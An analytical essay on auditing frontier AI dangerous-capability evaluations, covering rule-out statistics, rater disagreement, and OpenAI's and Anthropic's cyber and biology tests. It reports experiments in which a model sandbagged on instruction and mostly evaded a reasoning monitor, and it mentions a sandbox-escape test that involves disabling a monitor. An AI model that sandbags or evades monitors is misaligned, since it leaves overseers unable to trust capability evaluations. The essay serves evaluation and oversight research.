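The AI Security Institute argues that when there are many routes, developers need only test the easiest dangerous actions, because a system that can't do those very likely can't do harder ones. It considers this approach good for systems with low enough capabilities. The approach's weakness is that someone has to know which route is easiest for an AI system, which may not be the easiest one for people.

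*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offers a format that would let others check such reasoning. A developer divides the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The argument goes from the ways harm could happen, to tasks that stand in for them, to the test results. An auditor could mark each link as "and" or "or".

### The example suite under both readings

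Suppose a model fails all 60 tasks in the example suite, which is the best possible result for a rule-out claim.

If the threshold required all twelve objectives, the developer could rely on the exploitation tasks alone. The five untested objectives wouldn't matter, because a whole attack can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. Failing all 24 exploitation tasks puts the model's success rate on such tasks below about 12%, at 95% confidence. Failing 18 more would lower the bound to 7%, but adding those tasks would also lower Webb's balance index.

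If any one of the twelve objectives were enough on its own, the rule-out claim would fail whatever the results, because the suite would provide no evidence about five of them. The suite would still pass Webb's range rule for the list as a whole, because it covers seven of the twelve objectives (58%).

OpenAI's High cyber level combines the two. The framework joins two routes with an "OR", and each route has several steps. Automating "discovery and exploitation" requires both, so the 24 failures on exploitation are fairly good evidence that the system can't reach the level by that route.

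They are weaker evidence against the other route, automating a whole cyber operation, because an attacker can also get in with a deceptive email, and the suite has no tasks on delivery. Exfiltration isn't always necessary either, since a saboteur aims to disrupt systems rather than steal data. Lateral movement is a better step to test, because most attacks on a company network have to get beyond the first computer. But the suite has only three tasks on it, and failing all three is compatible with a success rate of 63%. None of Webb's criteria would reveal that the suite has 24 tasks on a step an attacker can sometimes avoid and only three on one that is much harder to avoid.

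### How doubt builds up over several routes

Every extra route is another chance to be wrong. If a developer is 95% sure that a model lacks each of three routes, and the errors are independent, its confidence that the model lacks all three is only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. With twelve routes, it drops to 54%. Errors often aren't independent, for instance when the same poor tools spoil every test, and then the confidence for three routes could be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

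To be 95% sure about all three routes together, the developer has to be about 98.3% sure about each. Ruling out a success rate of 5% or more then takes 80 failures per route instead of 59, or 240 tasks in total instead of 177.

A regulator might instead ask how often such tests would clear a model that does have one of the routes. Extra routes don't increase this risk. A model with a 5% success rate on one route has about a 5% chance of failing all 59 tasks on that route, and the tasks on other routes can only lower the chance of a wrong clearance. Fifty-nine tasks per route are therefore enough to keep the chance of clearing such a model to about one in twenty.

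How sure the developer can be about a particular model also depends on what it had reason to believe before the tests. Suppose the model either succeeds 5% of the time or has no ability at all. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, 59 failures make the developer about 95% sure that the model has no ability. If the developer thought the model was 90% likely to have some ability, perhaps because its predecessor nearly did, the same 59 failures leave the developer only about 70% sure.

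### Stricter levels and what they cost

The levels below are a proposal for rule-out claims. Nobody has tried them on a real suite.

| Criterion | Webb's level | Level for a rule-out claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | 6 tasks per category | 59 failures out of 59 on a necessary step of every route | Calculated from a 5% success rate and 95% confidence, which are both conventions |
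| Depth-of-knowledge consistency | At least 50% of tasks at or above the level of their objective | Count only tasks at or below that level | Argued |
| Range of knowledge | At least 50% of objectives | Every listed route, with at least one necessary step in each | Argued |
| Balance of representation | Index of at least 0.7 | No minimum | Argued |

A different convention could easily be right for a particular threshold. An attacker with a success rate of only 5 per cent who can try 14 similar targets has about an even chance of breaking into at least one. The success rate to exclude should therefore come from the threat model.

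The confidence level could depend on the harm a wrong decision would do. Under Kaur's rule, a regulator compares the harm from releasing an unsafe model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times more harmful, and the model was as likely to be unsafe as safe before the tests, the results have to shift the odds towards safe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model would succeed on 5% of its attempts at a route, that takes 90 failures with no successes.

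The number of tasks needed depends mostly on how the threshold is structured. With exploitation and lateral movement as the necessary steps for the two named routes to the High level, the example suite needs 35 more tasks on exploitation and 56 more on lateral movement, for a total of 151 instead of 60. If each of the twelve objectives were a separate route, it would need 708. Working out which steps are necessary could save a developer more than 500 tasks, but a mistake in that reasoning would undermine the claim that the system lacks the capability.

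If the model solves one task on a route, the developer needs 93 tasks instead of 59 to establish the same bound, and would also have to explain why that success doesn't matter.

### When a developer can't rule a threshold out

No suite can test every route, because the wording of both cyber levels allows routes that nobody has listed. An attacker might use one of those routes, so a developer that took the stricter levels literally could never complete a rule-out claim.

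A developer can respond by treating a threshold as reached unless it can rule that out. A comment in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* describes such a rule. Testers estimate a range for the model's capabilities, and the developer treats the model differently if the 95% upper bound crosses an agreed level. This gives the developer a reason to fill gaps in the evidence, because they count against the developer.

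OpenAI did something similar with Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgment, it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification. But OpenAI had already paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and had begun monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. Later that month many workloads were still on hold, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

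On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Experts had given Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, then supervised it without offering ideas. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits. Because OpenAI was making a rule-in claim, one of the level's two routes was enough, and it didn't also have to show that Astra could devise novel attack strategies.

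The evidence leaves some doubt about whether Astra meets the classification's exact wording, which requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. The security company Irregular also tested Astra, and its tests turned up new flaws in phones and cloud databases but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The doubt matters less because OpenAI did not use it to avoid the classification.

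The phrase "cannot rule out" had a narrower meaning here than in the rule above. OpenAI used it because Astra had performed strongly, not because the tests left out some routes. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model is below a threshold if it doesn't reach preset scores on automated tests. A model that scored low on a suite with many gaps could therefore be judged below the threshold, even though nobody had ruled the capability out.

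OpenAI's decision about Astra's biological capabilities shows why this matters. A model reaches the Critical level for biology if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, *or* if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests, all of biological design, and Astra scored below the cut-off on each (0.40 against 0.60 on the protein test, for example). OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical.

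That conclusion is reasonable for novel threats, which presumably require design. But a known agent already has a design, so a system that automated its production could reach the Critical level without the skill the four tests measure. OpenAI says it is still refining the tests and plans to cover more risk pathways, and it names laboratory automation as a bottleneck it wants to monitor. Until a test covers automated production, the results can't rule out that route to the Critical level.

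OpenAI was more cautious about the High level for biology. Astra exceeded the set score on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High but acknowledged that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

Precaution also has drawbacks, because safeguards delay or block legitimate work, including network defense. If developers treated every untested route as a reason to classify a model, nearly every capable model would end up at the highest level, and the levels would no longer distinguish between them. A sensible compromise might be to require evidence on every listed route and treat unlisted ones as a reason for continued monitoring.

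### Failures that come from weak testing

A suite could cover every route and still support a false rule-out claim if the testers didn't bring out the model's full capabilities. Doing so is called *elicitation*, and it includes choosing the tools, instructions, time limit and amount of computing power. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's capabilities, but a rule-out claim requires a ceiling.

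A model might solve 20% of lateral movement tasks for an attacker with good tools, but only 2% with the plain command line that a tester provides. It would almost certainly solve at least one of 59 tasks with good tools, but would have a 30% chance of failing them all with the command line. If it failed them all, the developer would report a success rate below 5%. Adding tasks would make it less likely that the model fails every one, but no number of tasks would help if the missing tool made success impossible.

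The time a system is given can matter as much as its tools. Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on the browser, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That attack worked only on a version without some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Astra had web access and could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets in tests run without access to the public internet, but its targets were also different, so the set-up may not explain the result.

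A model may also refuse to answer. OpenAI found that Astra answered 63% of 60 biology questions correctly, below the 80% cut-off. The result rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and incomplete safe answers as successes. This probably overstates what the model knows, but a claim that a model lacks a capability should err in that direction.

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to correct. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy dropped from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately gotten wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests show that it can sandbag, but not that it did so in the capability tests.

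Kaur recommends checking the tests on a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability. Suppose such a model solves 40% of the tasks when experts set it up but only 10% with the tester's set-up. The tester's set-up then shows about a quarter of what the model can do. If the same ratio holds for the new model, a measured upper bound of 5% becomes about 20%. The ratio won't hold if the new model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. According to Kaur, developers often build suitable reference models but almost never report how well their tests work on them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether 59 failures are due to a weak model or a weak test.

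## How far can the result of such an audit be trusted?

The raters in the example suite agree about every task, but real raters often disagree. Several studies of school tests have examined how much these disagreements change the result.

### What happens when raters disagree

Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2003), in *Alignment and College Admissions*, asked 20 university staff and school teachers to compare a Californian high-school mathematics examination with what the University of California expects of new students. (This Webb is Noreen, not Norman.) Each rater's judgements of an item included its main topic, a second topic and a depth level. The university staff and the teachers agreed moderately to strongly about topics, and the examination seemed to match its targets well.

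Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2005) reported less reassuring results for the same examination in *Measurement Issues in the Alignment of Standards and Assessments*, which had a journal version in 2007. They again had 20 raters, probably the same people, but this time found considerable variability between them, and the match depended on which of them were counted. Both reports can be right, because two professions can agree on average while the people within each disagree. Most panels have only five to eight raters, so a different panel might have reached a different verdict.

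*Alignment of Mathematics State-level Standards and Assessments* (Webb, Herman and Webb, 2006), which Norman Webb co-wrote, found that reviewers disagreed substantially about which objectives the items matched. When the researchers took this disagreement into account, the match between tests and standards looked weaker. The relative coverage of individual standards also changed, so an auditor can't correct for disagreement by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

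Depth ratings have a similar problem. *How Item Writers Understand Depth of Knowledge* compares the depth levels chosen by item writers with those chosen by committees of educators for one Midwestern state's alternate tests, which are for pupils with severe cognitive disabilities. The two sets of ratings were somewhat inconsistent, with notable differences between subjects. The people who write an AI test suite might therefore misjudge its depth even if they aren't trying to make it look better than it is.

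Whole audits can also contradict each other. *A Systematic Review of Studies Aligning SAT Math* (Maryland Assessment Research Center, 2025) covers 20 studies of whether the SAT, a university entrance test, matches the algebra standards of 12 states. In Florida, a team in 2017 found too few questions on "statistics and the number system" in both versions of the test it studied, while auditors in 2018 found enough in both. But the 2017 team found at least one question for more than half of the state's standards, while the 2018 auditors did so for fewer than half.

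The standards had changed slightly between the two audits, and the test versions may have differed. The 2017 team also limited raters to matching each question with at most two standards. That limit might explain why the team counted fewer hits, but not why it found wider coverage.

### How an average hides disagreement

Suppose the developer of the example suite adds one task to "staying and moving", in which the model must keep a hidden program running on a practice computer and send it instructions. Of six raters, two match the task to persistence, two to evasion, and two to command and control. None of these objectives had a task before, and the raters agree about everything else.

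Each rater now counts three of the category's five objectives as tested, so each reports a range of 60%. The average is therefore 60%, and the category rises from "weakly met" to "met". Webb also reports how much raters' figures vary, but here the variation is zero because all six reached the same percentage, though for different reasons.

| Rule for counting an objective | Objectives counted | Range | Verdict |
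|---|---|---|---|
| Average the raters' separate figures, as Webb does | 3 of 5 for each rater | 60% | Met |
| Count it if at least 70% of raters chose it | 2 of 5 | 40% | Weakly met |
| Count it if any rater chose it | 5 of 5 | 100% | Met |

The 70% rule comes from older studies of content validity. Martone and Sireci describe one in which ten experts sorted the items of a national science test, and an item passed if at least seven put it in the area it was written for. But that test had only three content areas, and agreement is harder to reach with twelve objectives. With six raters, the rule requires five to agree. An auditor could report both the average and the stricter figure, since a large gap between them is a sign that the raters disagree or the objectives overlap.

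Small disagreements between raters can also change a verdict when a score is close to a cut-off. "Getting in" just passes on depth, with 21 of its 42 tasks at level. If one of six raters puts one of those 21 tasks a level too low, the average falls to 49.6% and the verdict becomes "weakly met".

Webb (2009) addressed some of these problems in a design for comparing a national test with other examinations. As in the Wisconsin study, raters discuss an item if no majority agrees on its objective, but here they also discuss it if their depth levels aren't adjacent. Because complexity is a continuum, raters can split between levels 1 and 2 without discussing the item, but they have to discuss a split between 1 and 3.

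The design also has two panels of six to eight people, who train together and then rate the same items separately. If their results differ by more than five percentage points, the organisers look for the reason. In "getting in", the panels' depth scores would differ by that much if they disagreed about three tasks. In "achieving the aim", which has only six tasks, disagreeing about one task would put them 17 points apart.

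Raters may disagree more about AI suites than about school tests because another of Webb's rules tells them to match an item to an objective only if the objective is *necessary* for a correct answer. If a model can enter a practice network either through a software flaw or with a guessed password, neither skill is necessary. A strict rater would record no hit, and a lenient one might record two. The auditor has to settle such cases during training, before the panels separate.

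### Who would sit on the panel?

States typically hire an outside firm for alignment studies, according to ASCD's *An Unintentional Deception*. Webb's 2009 design also bars employees of commercial testing companies from the panels. A comparable panel for the High cyber level might include people who attack networks for clients, people who respond to real break-ins, and people who build practice networks. None of them should work for the developer, a competitor or the company that built the suite.

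This may be hard to arrange for CB-2, since Anthropic thinks there might be only hundreds of relevant specialists, and some of the best qualified may already advise AI developers. If an auditor can't find enough people without such ties, it should at least publish the ties and put people with different ties on each panel.

The work would also take much longer. Webb expects a rater to need about two minutes for a multiple-choice item and five for one with a written answer, so 60 items take at most five hours. A rater might need two hours to understand a simulated network of 20 computers. If half of the example suite's tasks were like that, each rater would need more than 60 hours, and two panels of six would need about 750 hours in total.

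Secrecy also makes the audit harder to check. School raters handle unpublished questions too, but some AI tasks describe dangerous methods, and a leaked task could end up in a model's training data. Raters could read the tasks at the developer's offices or at a government institute, then publish only the list of objectives and their ratings for each numbered task. Outsiders could repeat the arithmetic but not the judgments behind it, which removes much of the advantage of Webb's explicit numbers. A second panel can only partly make up for this.

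The panel needs to see the tasks in full, though a developer may prefer to show summaries, because a task's depth depends on details that summaries leave out. If raters can see only some of the tasks in full, the auditor should choose them at random. The developer could also give the auditor a digital fingerprint of the suite before the rating starts, which would reveal nothing about the tasks but would no longer match if someone later replaced one.

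### The developer's interest in the result

The SAT studies suggest that an audit can find a closer match when the test's maker does it. In 12 studies, raters matched actual questions to a state's standards, and on average they found a question for 42% of the standards. Seven other studies compared the SAT's written specifications with the standards and found a match for 62%. The College Board, which makes the SAT, carried out five of these seven and didn't report how many people did the matching.

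The higher figure isn't proof of bias, since a specification covers everything the test might ask, while one version of the test has at most 58 questions. But the vendor relied on the method that gives more favourable results and left out the information readers need to check those results. An AI developer could do the same by comparing a threshold with a description of its suite instead of the tasks. The Maryland Assessment Research Center, which conducted four of the 20 studies, recommends that independent agencies do such work.

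Formal independence may not be enough if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator or another outside body could select the second panel, and the auditor could publish both panels' figures without first letting the developer comment on the verdict. The developer should still be able to correct factual errors, such as a wrong account of which tools a model gets.

### Language models as raters

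Because expert panels are slow and expensive, developers may want a language model to do the rating. The Maryland Assessment Research Center calls AI a promising way to reduce cost and subjectivity, but it didn't test this in its review.

The most relevant agreement figure is Gemini's kappa of 0.75 in the mapping to the EU's list, but those labels were for broad capabilities, and most of the questions were short. No published study appears to have compared a language model with an expert panel on Webb's objectives or depth levels for dangerous-capability tasks. A validation study would need enough examples of rare objectives. It should also report how well the experts agree with each other, because a model can hardly be expected to match a divided panel.

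Agreement among six runs of the same model is weaker evidence than agreement among six raters. If the model wrongly classifies every task with a password as a test of privilege escalation, it will probably repeat the mistake in each run, and the close agreement will make the ratings look more reliable than they are. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, though similar training data may have led them to similar errors.

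Models have one advantage for rating secret suites, because a developer can run them on its own secure computers without showing the tasks to outsiders. The auditor should then choose the model and write its instructions, and the developer's own models shouldn't rate its suite. For now, models are probably safest as a check on human raters. The model rates every task, and the panel reviews the tasks on which it and the model disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree.

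### Tasks that models fail or pass for the wrong reason

A task can give the wrong result even if all the raters agree. A suite's scores on the four criteria depend on what its tasks are supposed to require, so they don't change if a task's scoring is broken. Webb's source-of-challenge check is meant to catch this by having raters flag items that pupils could fail or pass for the wrong reason.

However, the raters' comments don't affect the verdicts. An audit of a grade 5 mathematics test, published by the Florida Department of Education, lists the comments in a separate table from the results on the four criteria. A test could therefore get "yes" on all four criteria and still have several faulty items. In the Achieve method, by contrast, reviewers judge the source of challenge for every item.

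OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how many of a benchmark's tests can be flawed. The benchmark has 500 programming problems, in which a model changes a piece of software and automatic tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the benchmark even if all the others are sound. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model could pass without having the ability being tested.

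OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of this benchmark, because its own models compete on it. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Raters who only read the tasks could easily miss such flaws. They might correctly match a problem to an objective such as "repair a fault in unfamiliar code" without noticing that its tests reject some correct repairs. To find this out, someone has to run several different correct solutions, because a test may accept only the one its writer had in mind.

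OpenAI looked only at problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't describe typical tasks. But a rule-out claim depends entirely on failed tasks, where this kind of flaw is likely to be most common. Suppose a model fails all 24 exploitation tasks in the example suite, and an auditor finds that 14 of them, a similar share, reject correct solutions. Only ten failures still count, and the upper bound on the model's success rate rises from 12% to 26%. An auditor should therefore check the scoring of every task that a developer uses to claim that a model lacks a capability, and read a sample of the successful attempts for signs of shortcuts.

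### The missing blueprint

Martone and Sireci criticise Webb's method for not using the test's blueprint. Under Webb's method, a standard can count as well covered even if the test's makers wrote all the matching items for a different standard. The Achieve method starts by checking each item against the blueprint. If reviewers decide, for example, that items meant for number sense test algebra instead, the state learns that its number sense scores are based on too few questions.

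The same thing could happen in the example suite, where raters matched three tasks to lateral movement and nine to privilege escalation. Suppose the developer wrote six of the privilege escalation tasks to test lateral movement. It would then report a success rate for lateral movement based on nine tasks, only three of which the raters matched to it. Webb's tables would show three and nine whatever the developer had intended, so nobody would notice that the report used different labels.

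The Maryland Assessment Research Center, by contrast, lists Webb's method among those that do consider blueprints. Practice seems to have varied. Webb's 2009 design adds a comparison of the blueprints, but a single expert makes it before the panels rate any items.

Raters who know what a task is meant to test may simply agree, so for an AI suite it would be sensible to have the panel match the tasks without seeing the developer's labels, then compare its matches with those labels. If the developer has no blueprint, the auditor could ask it to state the purpose of each task before the rating begins.

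### Other evidence for what a score means

A suite could pass all these checks and its scores could still be misleading. Forte explains that the US professional standards for testing list five sources of evidence for what a score means, and that the content of the test is only one of them. The other four would raise these questions about a cyber suite:

- cognitive processes: do the records of a model's attempts show it doing the kind of reasoning the task is meant to require?
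- internal structure: do results on related tasks, such as those on lateral movement, tend to go together?
- external relationships: do the scores agree with other evidence, such as how well people do with the model's help?
- consequences: do decisions based on the scores lead to the right safeguards?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues show why matching content isn't enough. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks said to measure the same thing ranked the models in a similar order. For safety benchmarks, the correlations were often weak. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as closely as benchmarks for the same capability.

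When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, a test for social bias, the ranking was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that this score may measure reasoning rather than bias. A panel would probably still match BBQ's questions to the objective of measuring bias without much argument, because the questions are about bias.

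The same could be true of a cyber suite. Tasks that all concern evasion might mostly measure how well a model writes code, and a new model might then score higher without having become better at hiding. Someone could test for this by running many models on two separately built sets of evasion tasks and on an ordinary programming benchmark. If the model rankings from each evasion set were closer to those from the programming benchmark than to those from the other evasion set, the scores would be poor evidence about evasion, even if the tasks matched the objective well. Desai and colleagues used only benchmarks where each item is a single question and answer, so their findings may not apply to long simulated attacks.

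## What would an audit of published evaluation suites find?

Webb's 1999 study gives some idea of what to expect. He compared mathematics and science tests with the standards of four states, partly to find out how well his own method worked. For mathematics, six reviewers followed much the same steps as the later Wisconsin panel. Martone and Sireci report the mathematics results:

| Criterion | Result |
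|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | Strongest: three of the four states met it |
| Balance of representation | Met: items were spread evenly over the objectives that had any |
| Depth-of-knowledge consistency | Weak: items were generally less demanding than the objectives |
| Range of knowledge | Weak: items covered too few of the objectives |

Even the states that met the first criterion had many standards with fewer than six items. A test can pass as a whole while some of its standards fail, which is a good reason to score AI suites by category.

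Some of Webb's reviewers wanted to count near matches as well as exact ones, and they found it confusing to match one item to several objectives. Webb concluded that the reviewers needed more training. Raters of AI suites would often meet near matches, for example when a task uses office software and the threshold is about critical systems.

No panel has rated the AI suites below. The scores come from one reading of public documents, and the depth levels are based on short descriptions, so raters with the full tasks could well disagree. "Unknown" means only that this reading turned up no figure; the developer may have one and may have published it.

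### OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI's High level for biology covers models that can help novices create known threats, much like Anthropic's CB-1. Its Critical level covers models that can help experts create novel threats, much like CB-2, or that can complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI lists four current tests for each level in its system card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Level | Format | Tasks | Objective | Apparent DOK level |
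|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | Mark every true statement | 322 | Find out why a virology experiment failed | 2 or 3 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | High | Short written answer | 108 | Correct a faulty laboratory procedure | 2 or 3 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | High | Choose one of four answers | 60 | Know what only practitioners know | 1 or 2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | Written answer | Unknown | Find and fix real errors in experts' procedures | 3 |
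| Capsid packaging | Critical | Prediction | Unknown | Predict how well variants of a viral shell work | 2 or 3 |
| Protein function | Critical | Prediction | Unknown | Predict the effect of small changes to a human protein | 2 or 3 |
| Cell entry | Critical | Prediction | Unknown | Predict which virus proteins work with which cell receptors | 2 or 3 |
| Co-evolution | Critical | Prediction | Unknown | Predict how an evolving system will mutate | 3 |

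The three High tests with known sizes have 490 questions in total, far more than Webb's minimum of six if laboratory work is a single category. If each stage of making a biological weapon is a category, it is less clear that every stage has enough questions. OpenAI says the 60 tacit-knowledge questions span all five stages. An even spread would give each stage 12, but an uneven one could leave a stage with fewer than six.

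Range by stage is 100%, but that figure may depend entirely on those 60 questions, the shallowest in the suite. Several stages might no longer count as covered under the stricter count, which requires at least one task as demanding as the objective.

The depth score depends heavily on how the auditor writes the objectives. If the objective is to guide a novice through a whole project, it is at level 4, and depth-of-knowledge consistency is 0%. An objective to find out why an experiment failed is at level 3, and consistency could range from 22%, if only the ProtocolQA questions are that demanding, to 88%, if the virology questions are too. The virology questions make up two thirds of the total, so a panel should spend most of its time on them.

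The balance index over the three tests is 0.68, or "weakly met", because the virology set is large. This imbalance matters little, since OpenAI sets a separate cut-off for each test. The ProtocolQA cut-off is 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience. Astra scored 41%, or 45% if refusals count as successes.

Astra fell short on only one of the four High tests, ProtocolQA. That test requires written answers, but TroubleshootingBench does too, and Astra passed it, so the format alone probably doesn't explain the result. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated and is considering retiring them, which would leave two tests for the High level.

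At the Critical level, OpenAI names two important bottlenecks, creative ideation and the design of new pathogens. All four tests are about design, so they cover one of the two, and the range is 50%, exactly Webb's minimum. If the auditor adds a third item, the route in which a system does everything itself, the range falls to 33% and the suite fails.

Counting the Critical tasks is harder. In the protein test, for instance, the model makes predictions for many variants of one protein. By the rule proposed earlier, each prediction is a separate task, because the model can attempt it whatever happens on the others. But a model that happens to know a lot about that protein could do well on all of them, so an auditor should report both the number of predictions and the number of proteins.

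Besides these tests, OpenAI cites red-teaming, outside testing and earlier studies of how much models help people in a laboratory. The laboratory studies are the part of its evidence most likely to reach level 4.

### Anthropic's trials with experts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across its tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

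The list of tests behind such decisions keeps changing, so an audit has to name the model as well as the developer. Anthropic (2025) named ten biology evaluations in its report on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists uplift trials and expert red-teaming among its tests, and in May 2026 Anthropic added an automated test of RNA sequence design.

The newest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the model's system card on a trial in which teams of experts used the model on one of two projects, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths.

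| Evaluation | Format | Tasks | Objective | Apparent DOK level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage project | Experts use the model, then graders score their reports | 1 project, 16 participants | Replace scarce expertise | 4 |
| Rare-earth project | The same | 1 project, 16 participants | Replace scarce expertise | 4 |
| RNA sequence design | Automated | Unknown | Design a biological sequence | Unknown |
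| Uplift trials (Opus 4.6) | People work with the model | Unknown | Help people do a task | Probably 4 |
| Expert red-teaming (Opus 4.6) | Specialists probe the model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The two expert projects score almost the opposite of a question set. They score 100% on depth, because each requires planning and connected work that a short question can't include, but they fail categorical concurrence because there are only two of them. Having 32 participants doesn't increase the number of tasks, just as repeated runs don't. If the phage project happened to suit the model unusually well, all 16 people who worked on it would have benefited.

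Range depends on how much of CB-2 a written report can cover. Anthropic's text lists four stages of the work, from design to dissemination. Range would be 25% if raters matched the reports only to design, and higher if they also accepted a plan for a later stage as a match.

The results show why the wording of the objective matters. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. If 16 hours is about two working days, the model made the experts more than seven times as fast. Yet no report from any of these trials, including earlier ones, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

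CB-2 now covers whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, so feasibility, which is low, matters more than the time saved, which looks large. The time saved would be more relevant under the old wording, which was about help to expert-backed teams. Anthropic also found that the model often misjudged how novel an idea was and which technical details mattered. If good judgment is a necessary step, consistent failure at it supports the claim that the model is below CB-2, even with only two projects.

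Mowshowitz criticizes that reasoning in an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.8*. He argues that the new wording rests on the assumption that the lack of a world-class specialist is the only bottleneck, when many barriers together make such weapons hard to develop. He thinks a well-funded state might manage with second-tier experts. If he is right, a model could be dangerous by lowering several barriers a little, and the auditor would need objectives for all of them. In the newer review, Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but says Anthropic should make clear what result would have changed its decision. Webb's cut-offs wouldn't identify that result, since they apply to the suite and not to the model's score.

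### OpenAI's cyber tests

Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. In November the company released a version of it for security work, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI rates it Critical too. The table combines tests of the two models. The results for the newer one come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) and BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?*

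| Test | What the model does | Tasks | Objective | Apparent DOK level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploits a specified flaw in a remote target | Unknown | Exploitation | 3 |
| RemoteExploitBench | Attacks business software such as GitLab and Jenkins | Unknown | Exploitation | 3 |
| Black-box search | Looks for flaws without the source code | Unknown | Vulnerability discovery | 3 or 4 |
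| Firefox search | Looks for unknown flaws in a browser | 1 program, 81 serious flaws found | Vulnerability discovery | 4 |
| Linux kernel work | Builds working exploits | 1 program, 948 flaws exploited | Vulnerability discovery, exploitation | 3 or 4 |
| Browser and operating system (Astra) | Finds unknown flaws and exploits them | 2 programs | Vulnerability discovery, exploitation | 4 |
| Sneaky Sandbox Escape (Astra) | Breaks out of a restricted environment and disables a monitor | 40 coding tasks, 10 sandboxes | Privilege escalation, evasion | 1 with full guidance, 3 without |
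| Laboratory tests with Dragos | Handles requests from network discovery to data extraction and device actions | Unknown | Reconnaissance, exfiltration, disruption | Unknown |
| ExploitGym Honeypot | Avoids a service that is out of scope | Unknown | None | – |

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, which is 158 times Webb's minimum if each flaw is a task. But the Critical level requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and the kernel is only one system, as is Firefox with its 81 flaws. A panel would have to decide before counting whether a task is a flaw or a system, because the category could pass easily if flaws are counted and fail if systems are.

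BusinessToday reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, so the other 360 of the 948 exploits don't count towards the zero-day route either. The researchers' role matters too, because the Critical level requires the model to work without human intervention.

The Firefox and Linux figures are also counts of successes without the number of attempts, so they give no success rate and couldn't support a rule-out claim.

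Cyber suites do much better on depth than biology suites. Finding an unknown flaw in a heavily tested browser is a good example of level 4 work, and the raters would probably put the objective at that level too. ExploitGym is less demanding because the model is told which flaw to exploit. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on it, which leaves room to measure progress, while the 95% score on RemoteExploitBench leaves very little.

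The other way to reach the Critical level is to carry out a novel attack from start to finish, so the twelve objectives in the example list are also useful here. The next table shows range with and without the sandbox and Dragos tests. The percentages are minimums because OpenAI may have run other tests.

| Category | Benchmarks and flaw searches only | With the sandbox and Dragos tests |
|---|---|---|
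| Getting in | 2 of 4 (50%), met | 3 of 4 (75%), met |
| Staying and moving | 0 of 5 (0%), not met | 2 of 5 (40%), weakly met |
| Achieving the aim | 0 of 3 (0%), not met | 2 of 3 (67%), met |

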